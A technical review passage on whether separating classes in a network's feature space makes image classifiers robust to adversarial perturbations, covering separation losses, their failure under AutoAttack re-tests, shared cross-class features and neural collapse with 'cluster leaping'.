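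It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from using distance. In one variant, Lee and colleagues measured similarity by the angle between class means in feature space instead of by the network's probabilities. Robust accuracy on the worst class reached 29.6%, almost as high as before, but they noted that these similarities varied little between pairs of classes. If every pair is about equally similar, the variant mostly moves weight from easy classes to hard ones, regardless of their distance from each other. Much of DAFA's benefit may therefore come from favouring the hard classes, although we would expect its advantage over the earlier methods if neighbours mattered too.

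### Comparing whole networks

These experiments compare classes within a single network. Several researchers have asked whether networks that separate their classes better are also more robust overall. Raw feature distances are not comparable across networks because they depend on the scale of each network's features. The Davies–Bouldin index, a standard measure of how well data form clusters, removes this dependence by dividing the spread within clusters by the separation between them.

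For two classes, the Davies–Bouldin index adds their average distances from their own means and divides the sum by the distance between the means. If the spreads are 2 and 3 and the means are 10 apart, the ratio is 0.5, and it stays 0.5 when every feature grows tenfold. The index averages each class's largest ratio with any other class, so a lower value means better separation. It doesn't measure how far a pixel change moves an image in feature space, so two networks with the same index can require very different pixel changes to push an image across a class boundary.

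*MadNet* (2019) used this index to compare four ways of training a CIFAR-10 network. Each component of its defence improved the index, and the complete method had by far the best value. One of those components directly reduces how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in the input. Because class separation improved while this sensitivity fell, the comparison does not show which of the two changes would make a network more robust.

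Kotyan, Matsuki and Vargas (2022), in *Transferability of features for neural networks links to adversarial attacks and defences*, named a measure after the same index, but theirs covers only the spread within a class, not its separation from other classes. They trained each network on all classes except one, then gave it images of the missing class and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the classes it knew. A network trained without cats might consistently assign cat images mostly to dog and partly to deer, or its probabilities might differ for every image. The measure is the root-mean-square distance of these outputs from their average.

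An earlier version of the study, *Representation Quality Of Neural Networks Links To Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2019), correlates this spread with the average L2 size of the perturbations that attacks produced. The reported significance levels are consistent with each correlation being calculated across the ten classes within one network. Under PGD, the correlations for eight CIFAR-10 architectures ranged from −0.20 to −0.76, and three were significant at the 5% level. Classes with more consistent answers therefore tended to have larger perturbations.

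The size of a PGD perturbation is a poor measure of the input margin because it depends heavily on the budget and the number of steps. DeepFool is more suitable because it looks for a small perturbation that just crosses the boundary. Its correlations with spread ranged from −0.10 to −0.68, and only one of the eight was significant. All eight were negative, which gives some support to spread as a predictor, although Lee and colleagues found no correlation in their networks. However, the two studies measured spread differently, and Kotyan and colleagues used networks without adversarial training.

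In *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models*, Ho, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) compared 12 ImageNet networks with standard training, from AlexNet to two transformers. They measured how much the distances within classes overlapped with the distances between classes. This overlap accounted for only 27% of the variation in the networks' robustness to corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, and they rejected the simple idea that it predicts robustness. Their measure subtracts one distance from another instead of dividing, so it changes with the scale of the features, which may partly explain why it failed.

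Ho and colleagues had more success with cluster purity. An algorithm groups the feature vectors without using their labels, and the purity is the share of images that belong to the most common class in their group. They combined the purity scores from two such algorithms and divided by the network's ordinary accuracy. This measure accounted for 87% of the variation under corruptions, but at best 66% under DeepFool and 44% under FGSM. Purity depends on which images are neighbours rather than on the distance between class means, so a network can score well even when some means are close.

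*RDI* (2025) again uses distances, but its score doesn't depend on their scale. It subtracts the average within-class distance from the average distance between the class means and their common centre, then divides by the larger of the two. If the means lie an average of 10 units from the centre and the examples lie an average of 4 units from their own class means, the score is 0.6. The score correlated strongly with attack success across networks such as AlexNet, ResNet and DenseNet, and computing it took about a thirtieth as long as a PGD test.

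Two details weaken this result. The feature vectors have one entry per class, so the distances are measured between final scores, not between the richer features of the previous layer. The PGD test on CIFAR-10 had a perturbation budget of 0.1 but took only ten steps of 0.0025, which can move an image at most 0.025 from its starting point. A stronger attack might have produced a different ranking of the networks.

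*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) compares the features of an undefended network with those of several adversarially trained networks on MNIST. On unmodified digits, the undefended network scored best on two measures of how compact and distinct its classes were. Under attack, its features lost this structure, while the adversarially trained networks kept more of theirs.

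## Defences that push classes apart

A more direct way to test whether separating the classes makes a network robust is to train a network to keep its classes far apart and then attack it. Comparing networks that are already trained cannot show this, because they differ in many other ways. If closeness in feature space causes vulnerability, the extra distance should protect the network. Three groups built defences on this idea in 2019 and 2020, and all reported large gains in robust accuracy.

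### Pulling each class towards its own centre

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019) made the boldest version of the claim in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, writing that adversarial perturbations exist mainly because of "the close proximity of different class samples in the learned feature space". They blamed this closeness on the cross-entropy loss, which standard training minimises and which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. Minimising this loss pushes an example's features to the correct side of the decision boundary but doesn't explicitly enforce a wide gap between classes.

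Mustafa and colleagues added a second loss, the prototype conformity loss. Each class has a centre in feature space, which training adjusts along with the rest of the network. For an example of class y with features f, the loss is

‖f − c_y‖ − average over all other classes j of (‖f − c_j‖ + ‖c_y − c_j‖)

where c_y is the centre of the example's own class and c_j is the centre of another class. The first term pulls the example towards its own centre. The terms in brackets push it away from the other centres and push the centres away from each other.

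Suppose two centres are 10 apart, and an example lies between them, 2 from its own centre and 8 from the other. Its loss is 2 − (8 + 10) = −16. Moving the example onto its own centre lowers the loss to −20, and so does moving the other centre 2 farther away. But multiplying every feature and every centre by ten lowers the original loss to −160, so a lower loss can reflect a change of scale rather than better separation.

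The researchers applied the loss at several depths of a 110-layer ResNet and attacked the network on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 0.03. Robust accuracy was 0.01% without the loss, 13.6% with it at one late layer and 27.2% with it at three depths. Applying the loss only near the input gave no robustness and cut accuracy on unmodified images from 90.8% to 74.3%. Combining the loss with training on PGD examples raised robust accuracy to 46.7%.

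### What the guarantee leaves out

Mustafa and colleagues supported the loss with a proposition about the set of feature vectors that an attacker can reach from one image within the budget. The largest distance from the centre of this set to its edge is λ. If the closest examples of two classes are more than 2λ apart in feature space, the sets around them cannot overlap, so there is a boundary that no attack on these examples can cross. Yang and colleagues made much the same argument for distances in pixel space.

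The proposition treats λ as fixed, but λ depends on the network and can grow with its stretch. Suppose the closest examples are 10 apart and an attack can move features by 3. The condition holds, because 10 is more than twice 3. If further training moves the examples 100 apart but lets an attack move features by 60, the condition fails, because 100 is less than twice 60.

The prototype conformity loss increases the distance between the classes on unmodified images, but it contains no term for λ, so it does not directly control the other half of the condition.

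The loss also averages over the other classes, so training can lower it by moving cats farther from trucks without moving them farther from dogs. But the proposition concerns the closest pair of examples.

### Fixed and evenly spaced centres

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, avoided the problem of scale by fixing the centres before training. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss replaces cross-entropy altogether. For an example of class y with features z, it is

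½ ‖z − μ_y‖²

where μ_y is the fixed centre of that class. All centres have the same length, and the smallest angle between any two is as large as possible. Three centres form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes and centres of length 10, the setting that Pang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, every pair of centres is 14.9 apart. An example at its own centre then has a feature margin of about 7.5.

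Besides moving classes apart, Pang and colleagues wanted to pack each class's features tightly together. Learning a robust classifier seems to take more data than learning an ordinary one, and they hoped that tighter packing would make better use of the existing data. They argued that cross-entropy spreads features out instead. It depends only on the differences between logits, so it can keep falling as features move outwards.

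They tried to separate the effect of even spacing from that of pulling examples towards fixed centres by placing the centres at random on the same sphere. Under 50 steps of untargeted PGD at 8/255, robust accuracy was 3.6% with cross-entropy, 18.4% with random centres and 24.8% with evenly spaced ones. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from the fixed centres, and even spacing added about six percentage points.

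Spacing class centres evenly treats every pair of classes as equally different. Pang and colleagues doubted that this would suit datasets such as CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 groups of five. They suggested placing 20 widely spaced group centres first, then five class centres close around each, but left testing this to future work.

### Telling similar birds apart

Fine-grained recognition, the task of distinguishing very similar classes such as bird species, seems ideal for a separation defence. *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2020) examines four photographs of black-footed albatrosses. Under attack, one network labelled all four as another species of albatross. The network relied mostly on the beak for both species, and their beaks look alike. A second network sometimes relied on the background instead,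 such as the water around the bird.

Their defence works on parts of an image. For each location, the network computes a feature vector and an attention value for how much that location matters to the classification. Each class has several prototypes, learned reference points for these local features. One loss pulls high-attention locations towards the nearest prototype of the correct class, and a second pushes them away from the nearest prototype of any other class. Unlike the averaged loss of Mustafa and colleagues, the second loss acts directly on the nearest wrong class. The method also groups the background features of all classes together and gives them almost no influence on the prediction.

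Nakka and Salzmann tested the defence on images of 200 kinds of bird and 196 models of car, with perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 8/255. They attacked it with ten-step PGD, three other gradient-based methods and perturbations transferred from other networks. They reported that the defence sometimes matched or beat adversarial training without training on any adversarial examples. Mustafa and colleagues had relied on similar attacks. The result depends on whether such attacks were strong enough to test the defence.

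### The re-tests

The attacks in the original evaluations were too weak to properly test the two defences that Croce and Hein re-tested with AutoAttack in 2020. The table also includes a network trained with adversarial training but no separation loss. All results are for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Network | Unmodified images | Robust accuracy first reported | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
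|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity loss, ResNet-110 | 89.16% | 32.32% | 0.28% |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, ResNet-110 | 93.52% | 31.4% | 0.00% |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss with adversarial training, ResNet-32 | 80.89% | 55.0% | 43.48% |
| Adversarial training only, WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |

The 0.00% is for the version of Pang and colleagues' network trained without adversarial examples. For the prototype conformity loss, Croce and Hein used a network published by its developers, but their list doesn't show whether its training included adversarial examples. The 32.32% differs from both of the main PGD results in the original paper, which were 27.2% without adversarial training and 46.7% with it.

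Other kinds of defence failed too. In Croce and Hein's tests of 49 networks without random components, eight had robust accuracy more than 30 percentage points lower than reported. But the two results still contradict the idea that training a network to separate classes is enough to make it robust. Both networks were trained with a loss designed to keep the classes apart, and both classified about nine in ten unmodified images correctly, yet an attacker could change almost every prediction.

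### Why the first tests were too optimistic

The attacks that make up AutoAttack can differ greatly in how often they fool the same network. Against the Max-Mahalanobis network without adversarial training, an improved version of PGD that tries to increase the cross-entropy left 89.48% of test images correctly classified. The same method left none correctly classified when it instead used a loss that compares logits and does not depend on their scale.

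The wide spacing of the centres is a likely cause. If an example sits on its own class's centre and the logits are minus half the squared distances to the centres, the correct class has a logit of 0 and every other class has a logit of about −111. The softmax then gives each wrong class a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸, which the computer rounds to zero. PGD would have no gradient to follow, which is also why it failed on the CIFAR-10 network with very large logits. The training loss may therefore have stopped PGD, the usual test of robustness, from working.

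Pang and colleagues knew that ordinary attacks might fail, so in their own tests they replaced the cross-entropy loss with the distance to a class centre. Their untargeted attack pushed features away from the correct centre, but features that move in the wrong direction can end up far from that centre without getting closer to a boundary. They also tried a gradient-free attack, and robust accuracy under it fell from 57% to 37% as they gave it more computation.

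The tests of the prototype conformity loss had a simpler weakness. PGD took ten steps, each one tenth of the budget, so it could reach the edge of the allowed range only if every step went in the same direction. The improved PGD, which takes 100 steps and adjusts their size, lowered robust accuracy to 8.16% even with the cross-entropy loss.

Mustafa and colleagues had checked for hidden failures of this kind. Attacks with many steps beat attacks with one, attacks with full access to the network beat transferred ones, and larger perturbation budgets caused more errors. We would expect these results from a sound test, but they only rank the attacks against each other and can't show that the best one is close to the strongest possible.

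### How the attacks crossed the gap

One of Pang and colleagues' own measurements had already suggested that the distance gave little protection. They used an attack that searches for the smallest L2 perturbation that changes the prediction. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations it found had an average length of 0.07 for a ResNet-32 trained with cross-entropy and 0.17 for the same network trained with the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss. With adversarial training and cross-entropy, the average was at least 0.63. The centre loss more than doubled the average, but 0.17 is only about a third of the usual L2 budget of 0.5.

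We can use this to estimate the stretch. An image whose features lie at their class centre has a feature margin of about 7.5. If a perturbation of length 0.17 changes the prediction, the network must have enlarged it by a factor of at least 44 between input and features. With the same centres and a stretch of 5, the image would have an input margin of at least 1.5.

The re-tests therefore show that a network can place classes farther apart on unmodified images while small pixel changes still move its features far enough to cross the gap. They don't show that distance between classes is useless, because a fair test of separation also has to limit that movement.

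In *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024) propose a method with two parts. The first compacts each class and moves its features away from the decision boundaries. They argue that compactness or separation alone allows trivial solutions that do not improve the network. The second trains on noisy images and keeps each class's cluster of noisy features close to its cluster of clean ones. They focus mainly on random noise, however, and a network can withstand much larger random perturbations than adversarial ones.

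### Adding separation to adversarial training

Adversarial training limits how far an attack can usefully move the features, because the network must also classify the attacked images correctly. If distance between classes helps once this movement is limited, a separation loss should improve an adversarially trained network.

Results for the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss show little sign of this. Combined with adversarial training, the loss gave 43.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.04% for the network with adversarial training only. The second network was a much larger WideResNet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. But another entry in Croce and Hein's list, a ResNet-18 trained with a single-step form of adversarial training that needs little computation, reached 43.21%.

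Pang and colleagues compared the losses within one architecture. The reported 55.0% matches their result for training on untargeted attacks, where cross-entropy reached 53.9%. The gap was wider when they trained on targeted attacks, at 53.5% against 47.8%. All four figures were measured under PGD, and AutoAttack lowered the 55.0% by more than eleven points, so gains of one to six points may not hold under a stronger attack.

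### Removing the nearest neighbour's direction

*Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training* (Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2025) reported results under AutoAttack from the start. For each image in a training batch, the method finds the nearest example of another class in the network's output space. Before calculating the loss, it is supposed to remove the part of the image's vector that points in the same direction as this neighbour's vector. The network would have to recognise a cat that resembles a dog without relying on what the cat has in common with that dog.

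The formula in the paper does something else. If z is the image's vector and n is its neighbour's, it computes

z − λ · (z·n / ‖z‖²) · z

where λ sets the strength. This subtracts a multiple of z from z, so it changes the vector's length and not its direction. For example, with z = (3, 1), n = (2, 2) and λ = 1, the result is (0.6, 0.2), which still points the same way as z. Removing the part along n would give (1, −1), which is at right angles to n.

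Singh and colleagues set λ to 0.001, so for a neighbour very similar to the image the formula shortens the vector by about 0.1%. They prove that this lowers the stretch of the last layer. But shrinking all the logits by a common factor doesn't change any prediction, so lowering the stretch this way isn't evidence of robustness. The amount of shrinking depends on how well the image and its neighbour align, so the formula can still influence training, but with such a small λ the effect should be weak.

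They added the method to MART, a form of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified examples. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for a ResNet-18. Squeeze training, from 2023, also penalises the difference between the perturbations that raise the loss most and those that lower it most.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 47.49% | 25.13% | 44.98% |
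| MART with projection removal | 49.14% | 26.31% | 48.35% |
| TRADES | 49.37% | 24.71% | 49.51% |
| Squeeze training | 50.50% | 25.61% | 50.54% |

Projection removal improved on MART by 1 to 3.5 points. It did best of the four methods on CIFAR-100, but worse than TRADES and squeeze training on the other two datasets. In a larger network on CIFAR-10, its advantage over MART shrank to 0.23 points. Singh and colleagues took the results for the older methods from earlier papers instead of retraining those networks, so small differences in training could explain part of the gain.

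The classes did move apart. For attacked CIFAR-100 images from ten randomly chosen classes, the ratio of the spread between classes to the spread within them rose from 0.13 to 0.46. But robust accuracy under PGD stayed between 54.1% and 54.8% when the strength of projection removal, λ, varied from 0.0001 to 0.1. If projection removal were the main source of the robustness, we would expect a thousandfold change in its strength to have more effect.

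### Equal angles for unequal classes

Xian, Yang and Yu (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, provide a better test of the separation term, though on long-tailed datasets, where a few classes have many training images and most have few. In their main experiments the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest. They argue that the large classes dominate training and squeeze the small ones together in feature space.

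Their method has two parts. A separation term pushes the weight vectors of the last layer towards equal lengths and equal angles between them, much like the evenly spaced centres of Pang and colleagues. A manifold constraint changes the attack used in training. For each class, a small network learns to produce typical feature vectors, and the attack is penalised for moving an image's features away from anything that network can produce. Attacks at test time do not have this penalty.

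Unlike the earlier defences, this one comes with a theorem that includes the stretch. If features and weight vectors all have length 1, and θ is the smallest angle between two weight vectors, the theorem says that no perturbation changes the prediction as long as

ε < sin(θ/2) / L

where L is the stretch from L∞ changes in pixels to L2 changes in features. This can't hold for every image, because features halfway between two weight vectors lie on the boundary whatever the angle. It does hold for an image whose features coincide with the weight vector of its class. The feature margin is then at least sin(θ/2), and the condition is the familiar one that the input margin is at least the feature margin divided by the stretch.

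The formula also shows that widening the angles alone gains little. With 100 classes, widening the smallest angle from 60 degrees to the largest possible value, just over 90 degrees, raises sin(θ/2) from 0.50 to 0.71, which helps less than halving the stretch would.

Xian and colleagues tested each part separately on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100. The class averages in the table weight every class equally, however few images it has.

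| Training | Unmodified images, class average | AutoAttack, all images | AutoAttack, class average | AutoAttack, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 40.6% | 25.9% | 17.3% | 12.1% |
| With the manifold constraint | 42.1% | 27.6% | 19.4% | 15.8% |
| With the separation term | 45.3% | 28.6% | 21.8% | 14.9% |
| With both | 51.8% | 34.6% | 27.4% | 20.0% |

The separation term alone raised robust accuracy by 2.7 points overall and by 4.5 points when averaged across classes. Among these defences, this is the clearest evidence that separation helps when the training also controls the effect of attacks. But the class average rose by 4.7 points on unmodified images, about as much as under attack. Much of the benefit may come from recognising the small classes better even without an attack, and a balanced dataset would leave less room for that improvement.

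The two parts together added 8.7 points overall, about twice the sum of their separate gains. The theorem gives no reason to expect such a large interaction.

### Features that several classes share

These methods all assume that a network should make its classes as distinct as possible. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, found that the most robust networks rely more on what classes have in common. They call a feature cross-class if several classes share it, as cars and trucks share wheels, and class-specific if only one class has it.

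To measure how much a network uses shared features, they start from the logit of an image's own class. Apart from a constant, this logit is the sum of each feature multiplied by the class's weight for it. They list these products for attacked test images and average the lists within each class. The cosine similarity between two classes' lists is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if the classes have no features in common. The network's score is the sum of the positive similarities over all 90 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10 classes.

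Wei and colleagues tracked this score over 200 passes through the training data. Adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines while it keeps rising on the training images. In their network, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 47.8% after 108 passes and ended at 42.5%. The score was 16.7 after ten passes, 25.6 when robust accuracy peaked and 9.0 at the end. The average similarity between two classes therefore fell from about 0.28 to 0.10 as the network became less robust.

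Their explanation starts from the labels, which mark an image as entirely a car and not at all a truck. Wheels raise the logit for "truck" as well as the one for "car". Early in training this does little harm, because wheels also help to rule out cats and birds. Once the network classifies most training images correctly, the easiest way to lower the loss further is to stop using wheels. In one example, the network at its peak attended to the whole car, including the wheels, while the final network attended only to the roof and misclassified the attacked image.

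A small model shows why dropping shared features can hurt. It has three classes, each with one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one more. A feature has mean μ and standard deviation σ in the classes that have it and is zero in the others. The classifier gives weight w₁ to class-specific features and w₂ to shared ones, and an attacker can shift every feature by ε.

For an image of class 1, the feature that classes 1 and 2 share contributes equally to both classes' logits and cancels out when they are compared. The feature that classes 1 and 3 share raises the logit of class 1 but not that of class 2, so it helps to rule out class 2. With μ = 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.25, the logit of class 1 stays above that of class 2 under attack in about 69% of cases if w₂ is zero, and in about 76% if w₂ equals w₁. Wei and colleagues prove that robustness always increases with w₂ until w₂ equals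 w₁. Yet adversarial training in the same model sets w₂ to zero when the perturbation budget exceeds a threshold.

They also prove that soft labels, which assign some probability to the other classes, raise this threshold. In their experiments with knowledge distillation, where a network learns from another network's probabilities, the score and the robust accuracy changed little between the peak and the end of training. But soft labels could also reduce overfitting in other ways. The evidence on real networks shows that shared features and robustness decline together, but it doesn't show that losing the features causes the decline in robustness.

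### Separate classes with shared features

Training can push classes apart while keeping their shared features, as the same three-class model shows. With μ = 1, any two class means are 1.41 apart if the network uses only the class-specific features, and 2 apart if it also uses the shared features with equal weight. Each pair's similarity score, by Wei and colleagues' measure, rises from 0 to a third, even though the classes are farther apart. The three means are equally spaced in both cases, as a Max-Mahalanobis loss would require.

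This works because a feature shared by two classes separates both of them from the third. The scatter along the line between two class means stays the same. An attacker can now push examples 1.41 times as far along that line, but the distance that remains after the attack is also 1.41 times as large.

A separation loss would help if it added differences between cars and trucks that small pixel changes cannot easily erase, but it would do harm if it widened the gap by teaching the network to ignore wheels. We can't tell which has happened from the distance between class means. Bai and colleagues found that pulling the outputs of similar classes together during adversarial training slightly raised robust accuracy, which fits this view. The grouped centres that Pang and colleagues proposed would also separate classes while allowing for their similarities.

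An experiment could distinguish the two cases by adding a separation term to adversarial training and recording the distances between classes, the stretch and the similarity score after every pass through the data. If Wei and colleagues' explanation is right, robust accuracy should fall when the similarity score does, even if the class means are still moving apart. The networks would have to train well past their peak to show this. Singh and colleagues reported results only for the version of each network that did best under PGD, which would hide any later decline.

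## Neural collapse and its failure under attack

Pang and colleagues used a special loss to space their classes evenly, but networks trained long enough with ordinary cross-entropy approach the same arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found this in three network designs and seven datasets, and named it neural collapse. Collapsed networks are useful for testing whether closeness causes adversarial errors, because their classes are about as far apart as possible and have almost no spread.

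### The four properties

Training often reaches a point where the network classifies every training image correctly. The cross-entropy loss is still above zero then, and it keeps falling as the probabilities of the correct classes approach 1, so training can continue. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, reviews what happens to the features of the training images in this terminal phase:

1. The within-class spread shrinks towards zero, so all cat images end up with nearly the same features as the cat mean.
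2. The class means spread out evenly. They all lie at the same distance from their common centre, and seen from there, every pair of means forms the same angle.
3. Each class's weight vector in the last layer points in the same direction as its class mean, measured from the centre.
4. The network's predictions match those of the nearest-mean rule.

The angle depends only on the number of classes, C. Draw an arrow of length 1 from the centre towards each class mean. The arrows add up to zero, because the centre is the average of the means. The squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1) · cos θ, where θ is the angle between any two of them, and setting this to zero gives

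cos θ = −1/(C − 1)

A squared length can't be negative, so no arrangement can put every pair at a wider angle. The angle is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten, where the cosine is −1/9.

If every image maps to its class mean and the means lie at a given distance from their centre, no other arrangement of the means gives every class a larger feature margin.

Most proofs that collapse should occur use what Kothapalli calls the unconstrained features model, which assumes that the network is flexible enough to give each training image any features at all. Under common assumptions, the features and last-layer weights that minimize the loss form the collapsed arrangement. The model leaves out the images, so it can't predict how the features change when a pixel changes.

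### Why collapse seemed to promise robustness

Papyan and colleagues listed better robustness among the benefits of collapse, based on an argument about noise in feature space. If an example's features are its class mean plus a little Gaussian noise, equally large in every direction, then evenly spaced means are the best choice for keeping errors rare. The last layer's weight vectors are also evenly spaced, so the layer responds equally strongly in every direction that affects the prediction and has no especially weak one. Kothapalli's review repeats the claim that collapse should improve robustness. In the AIhub interview *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), members of the original group said they hoped to predict a network's robustness by measuring collapse on new images.

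*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) makes a related argument. If all training images of a class have nearly the same features, the network's output should be nearly constant around each of them. If the output varies little enough within a given distance of an image, that image has no adversarial examples within that distance.

The second step is sound, but the first doesn't follow from collapse alone. Collapse fixes the features at the training images but doesn't limit how they vary between those images, where the attacker looks for adversarial examples. The noise argument has a similar gap, because attackers change pixels rather than features.

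### Attacked images jump to another class

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested whether the arrangement holds when collapsed networks are attacked. They trained a VGG network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 passes through the data, well beyond zero training error. They perturbed the training images with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255 and, separately for comparison, with Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, this noise has an L2 length of about 1.7, which is also the maximum for the attack.

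The noise barely changed the arrangement, but the attack cut accuracy to zero. When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by their true classes, the features were widely scattered and the class averages were no longer at equal angles to one another.

The pattern returned when Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by the labels the network now gave them. For example, the average features of all images misclassified as "dog" pointed in almost the same direction from the centre as the original dog mean. The researchers call this "cluster leaping". The averages differed in length, but their angles to the original means were small compared with the 96 degrees between classes.

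An untargeted attack doesn't have to move the features to a wrong class's mean, because it only pushes them away from the correct class. Suppose the correct class is A and the attacker could place the features anywhere at a fixed distance from the centre. The logit gap in favour of a wrong class B would be largest in the direction of B's weight vector minus A's, which in a ten-class network is about 42 degrees away from B's mean. Averages can hide such deviations. If the images misclassified as B came equally from the nine other classes, the deviations would cancel and the average would point exactly at B's mean.

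Targeted attacks avoid this problem. Su and colleagues perturbed each image towards the class after its own in the class list, so each target received images from only one class. In the usual CIFAR-10 order, the goal was to have cars classified as birds and horses as ships. Every attack succeeded. The average features for each target class again pointed almost exactly along that class's mean and formed the same equal angles, although their lengths varied and the features of individual images remained scattered.

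So a perturbation of length at most 1.7 moved the features roughly as far as replacing the photograph with one from another class. In the sample of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images described earlier, any two photographs from different classes were at least 3.61 apart.

This rules out closeness in feature space as the cause of these errors. The class means were nearly as far apart as their distance from the centre allowed, and the training images had almost no spread around them. The errors came from the map from pixels to features. In terms of the earlier inequality, the feature margin was as large as the arrangement allows, but the stretch was large enough for small perturbations to cross it. Random noise of the same length did little harm because, as with linear classifiers, little of it points in the direction that changes the predicted class.

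Su and colleagues found the same jumps on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A fully collapsed network has no close pairs of classes, so their experiments don't show that closeness is harmless.

### Perfect outputs from a thin slice of the input

A network can separate its classes perfectly and still have tiny input margins. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, give an example that can be worked out exactly. They draw d random points in d dimensions, with every coordinate from a standard normal distribution, and give each point its own class. Their linear network outputs exactly 1 for a point's own class and 0 for all the others. These outputs are evenly spaced and have no spread within each class, much like the features in a collapsed network.

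The points are also about √(2d) apart, so a rule that assigns each input to the nearest point withstands any perturbation up to almost half that length. With 3,072 dimensions, as in CIFAR-10, that limit is more than 35. But Gao and colleagues prove that some perturbation whose length does not grow with d changes the network's prediction. Their proof constructs one with a typical length of about 2.

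The network is vulnerable because each class's output must be 0 for the other d − 1 points. The class's weight vector must therefore be at right angles to all of them, which leaves only one direction. The class's own point has a length of about √d, or 55 for d = 3,072, but its component along that direction has a length of only about 1. The class's score depends only on this component, so an attacker can change the prediction by removing it and adding a little in favour of another class.

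The theorem proves that the input margin can be small even when the inputs are well separated and the outputs are perfectly separated. It doesn't directly explain Su and colleagues' results, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes rather than 3,072 and its images are not random points. Gao and colleagues extend the argument to non-linear networks and report that trained networks, including some for ImageNet, behave much as their theory predicts.

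### The perturbation grows on the way through

Su and colleagues also looked for where in the network the attack takes effect. At each layer, they calculated the class means of the unmodified training images and assigned every attacked image to the class with the nearest mean. In the early layers of the networks with standard training, this rule labelled about 40% of the attacked training and test images correctly, while the complete network labelled none of them correctly.

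In those early layers, the attacked images also clustered about as tightly as the unmodified ones, and the difference appeared only in later layers. We would expect this if each layer enlarges the perturbation a little and the later layers move the image's representation across the decision boundary.

The attack targeted the final prediction, so the 40% is not a robust accuracy in the usual sense. An attacker who knew that the prediction came from an early layer would target that layer instead. The early layers of an adversarially trained network did worse on the same test, but Su and colleagues note that the two results are not directly comparable, because each network was attacked with perturbations built against it.

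### Training images and new images

Su and colleagues measured the jumps on training images, where collapse is strongest. An attacker usually has new images, and for those the collapse is much weaker. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured it with the ratio

average squared distance of examples from their class mean / average squared distance of class means from the centre

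If examples lie about 1 unit from their class mean and the class means lie 10 units from the centre, the ratio is 0.01. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the ratio appeared to approach zero for training images as training continued, but not for test images. The same difference between training and test images appeared on four other datasets, including MNIST and SVHN.

Hui and colleagues then varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000. With more images, the spread of the test images fell, but that of the training images at the end of training rose. Measuring collapse on training images alone can therefore mislead about how a network will treat new ones.

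They also explain why full collapse on test images is too much to expect. If every new image landed on the mean of its correct class, even a network trained on ten images could classify almost anything perfectly. The researchers interviewed by AIhub reported collapse on test images too, but it was much slower. The disagreement is partly about whether a shrinking spread counts as collapse if it never gets close to zero.

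Even on training images, the extent of collapse depends on the task and the length of training. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) cites measurements in which the variance within classes is about a ten-thousandth of the variance between them on MNIST, but exceeds it on a reduced version of ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse in a ResNet-50 or in BERT, a language model, when each was trained for the usual number of steps. Many networks in practical use are probably only partly collapsed.

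The extra spread gives test images smaller feature margins on average, which may make them more vulnerable. But the spread can't be the main cause of their vulnerability, since the attack succeeded just as completely on training images that had almost no spread.

In *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, Wu and Mondelli (2025) account for the data, which the unconstrained features model leaves out. They prove that within-class spread and test loss can vanish together in a three-layer network trained on well-separated data. Their result covers only unmodified inputs.

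### Attempts to impose a better arrangement

Some recent defences still try to gain robustness by controlling where the features lie. *3D-ANC* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) imposes the collapsed arrangement on networks that recognise objects from point clouds, which are sets of points in three dimensions. It raised one network's accuracy under attack on the ModelNet40 dataset from 27.2% to 80.9%. The method combines evenly spaced class directions with two further changes to training, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from even spacing. Pang and colleagues' evenly spaced centres also produced large gains at first, but these disappeared under AutoAttack.

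*CCAR* (2026) argues against evenly spaced class means because they spread the information about each class over all feature dimensions. It proposes separate blocks of features instead, with nearly empty regions between them to absorb perturbations. But the jumps that Su and colleagues observed crossed almost the entire distance between two class means, so such regions would help only if there were also a limit on how much the network amplifies small changes to its input.

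### Collapse under adversarial training

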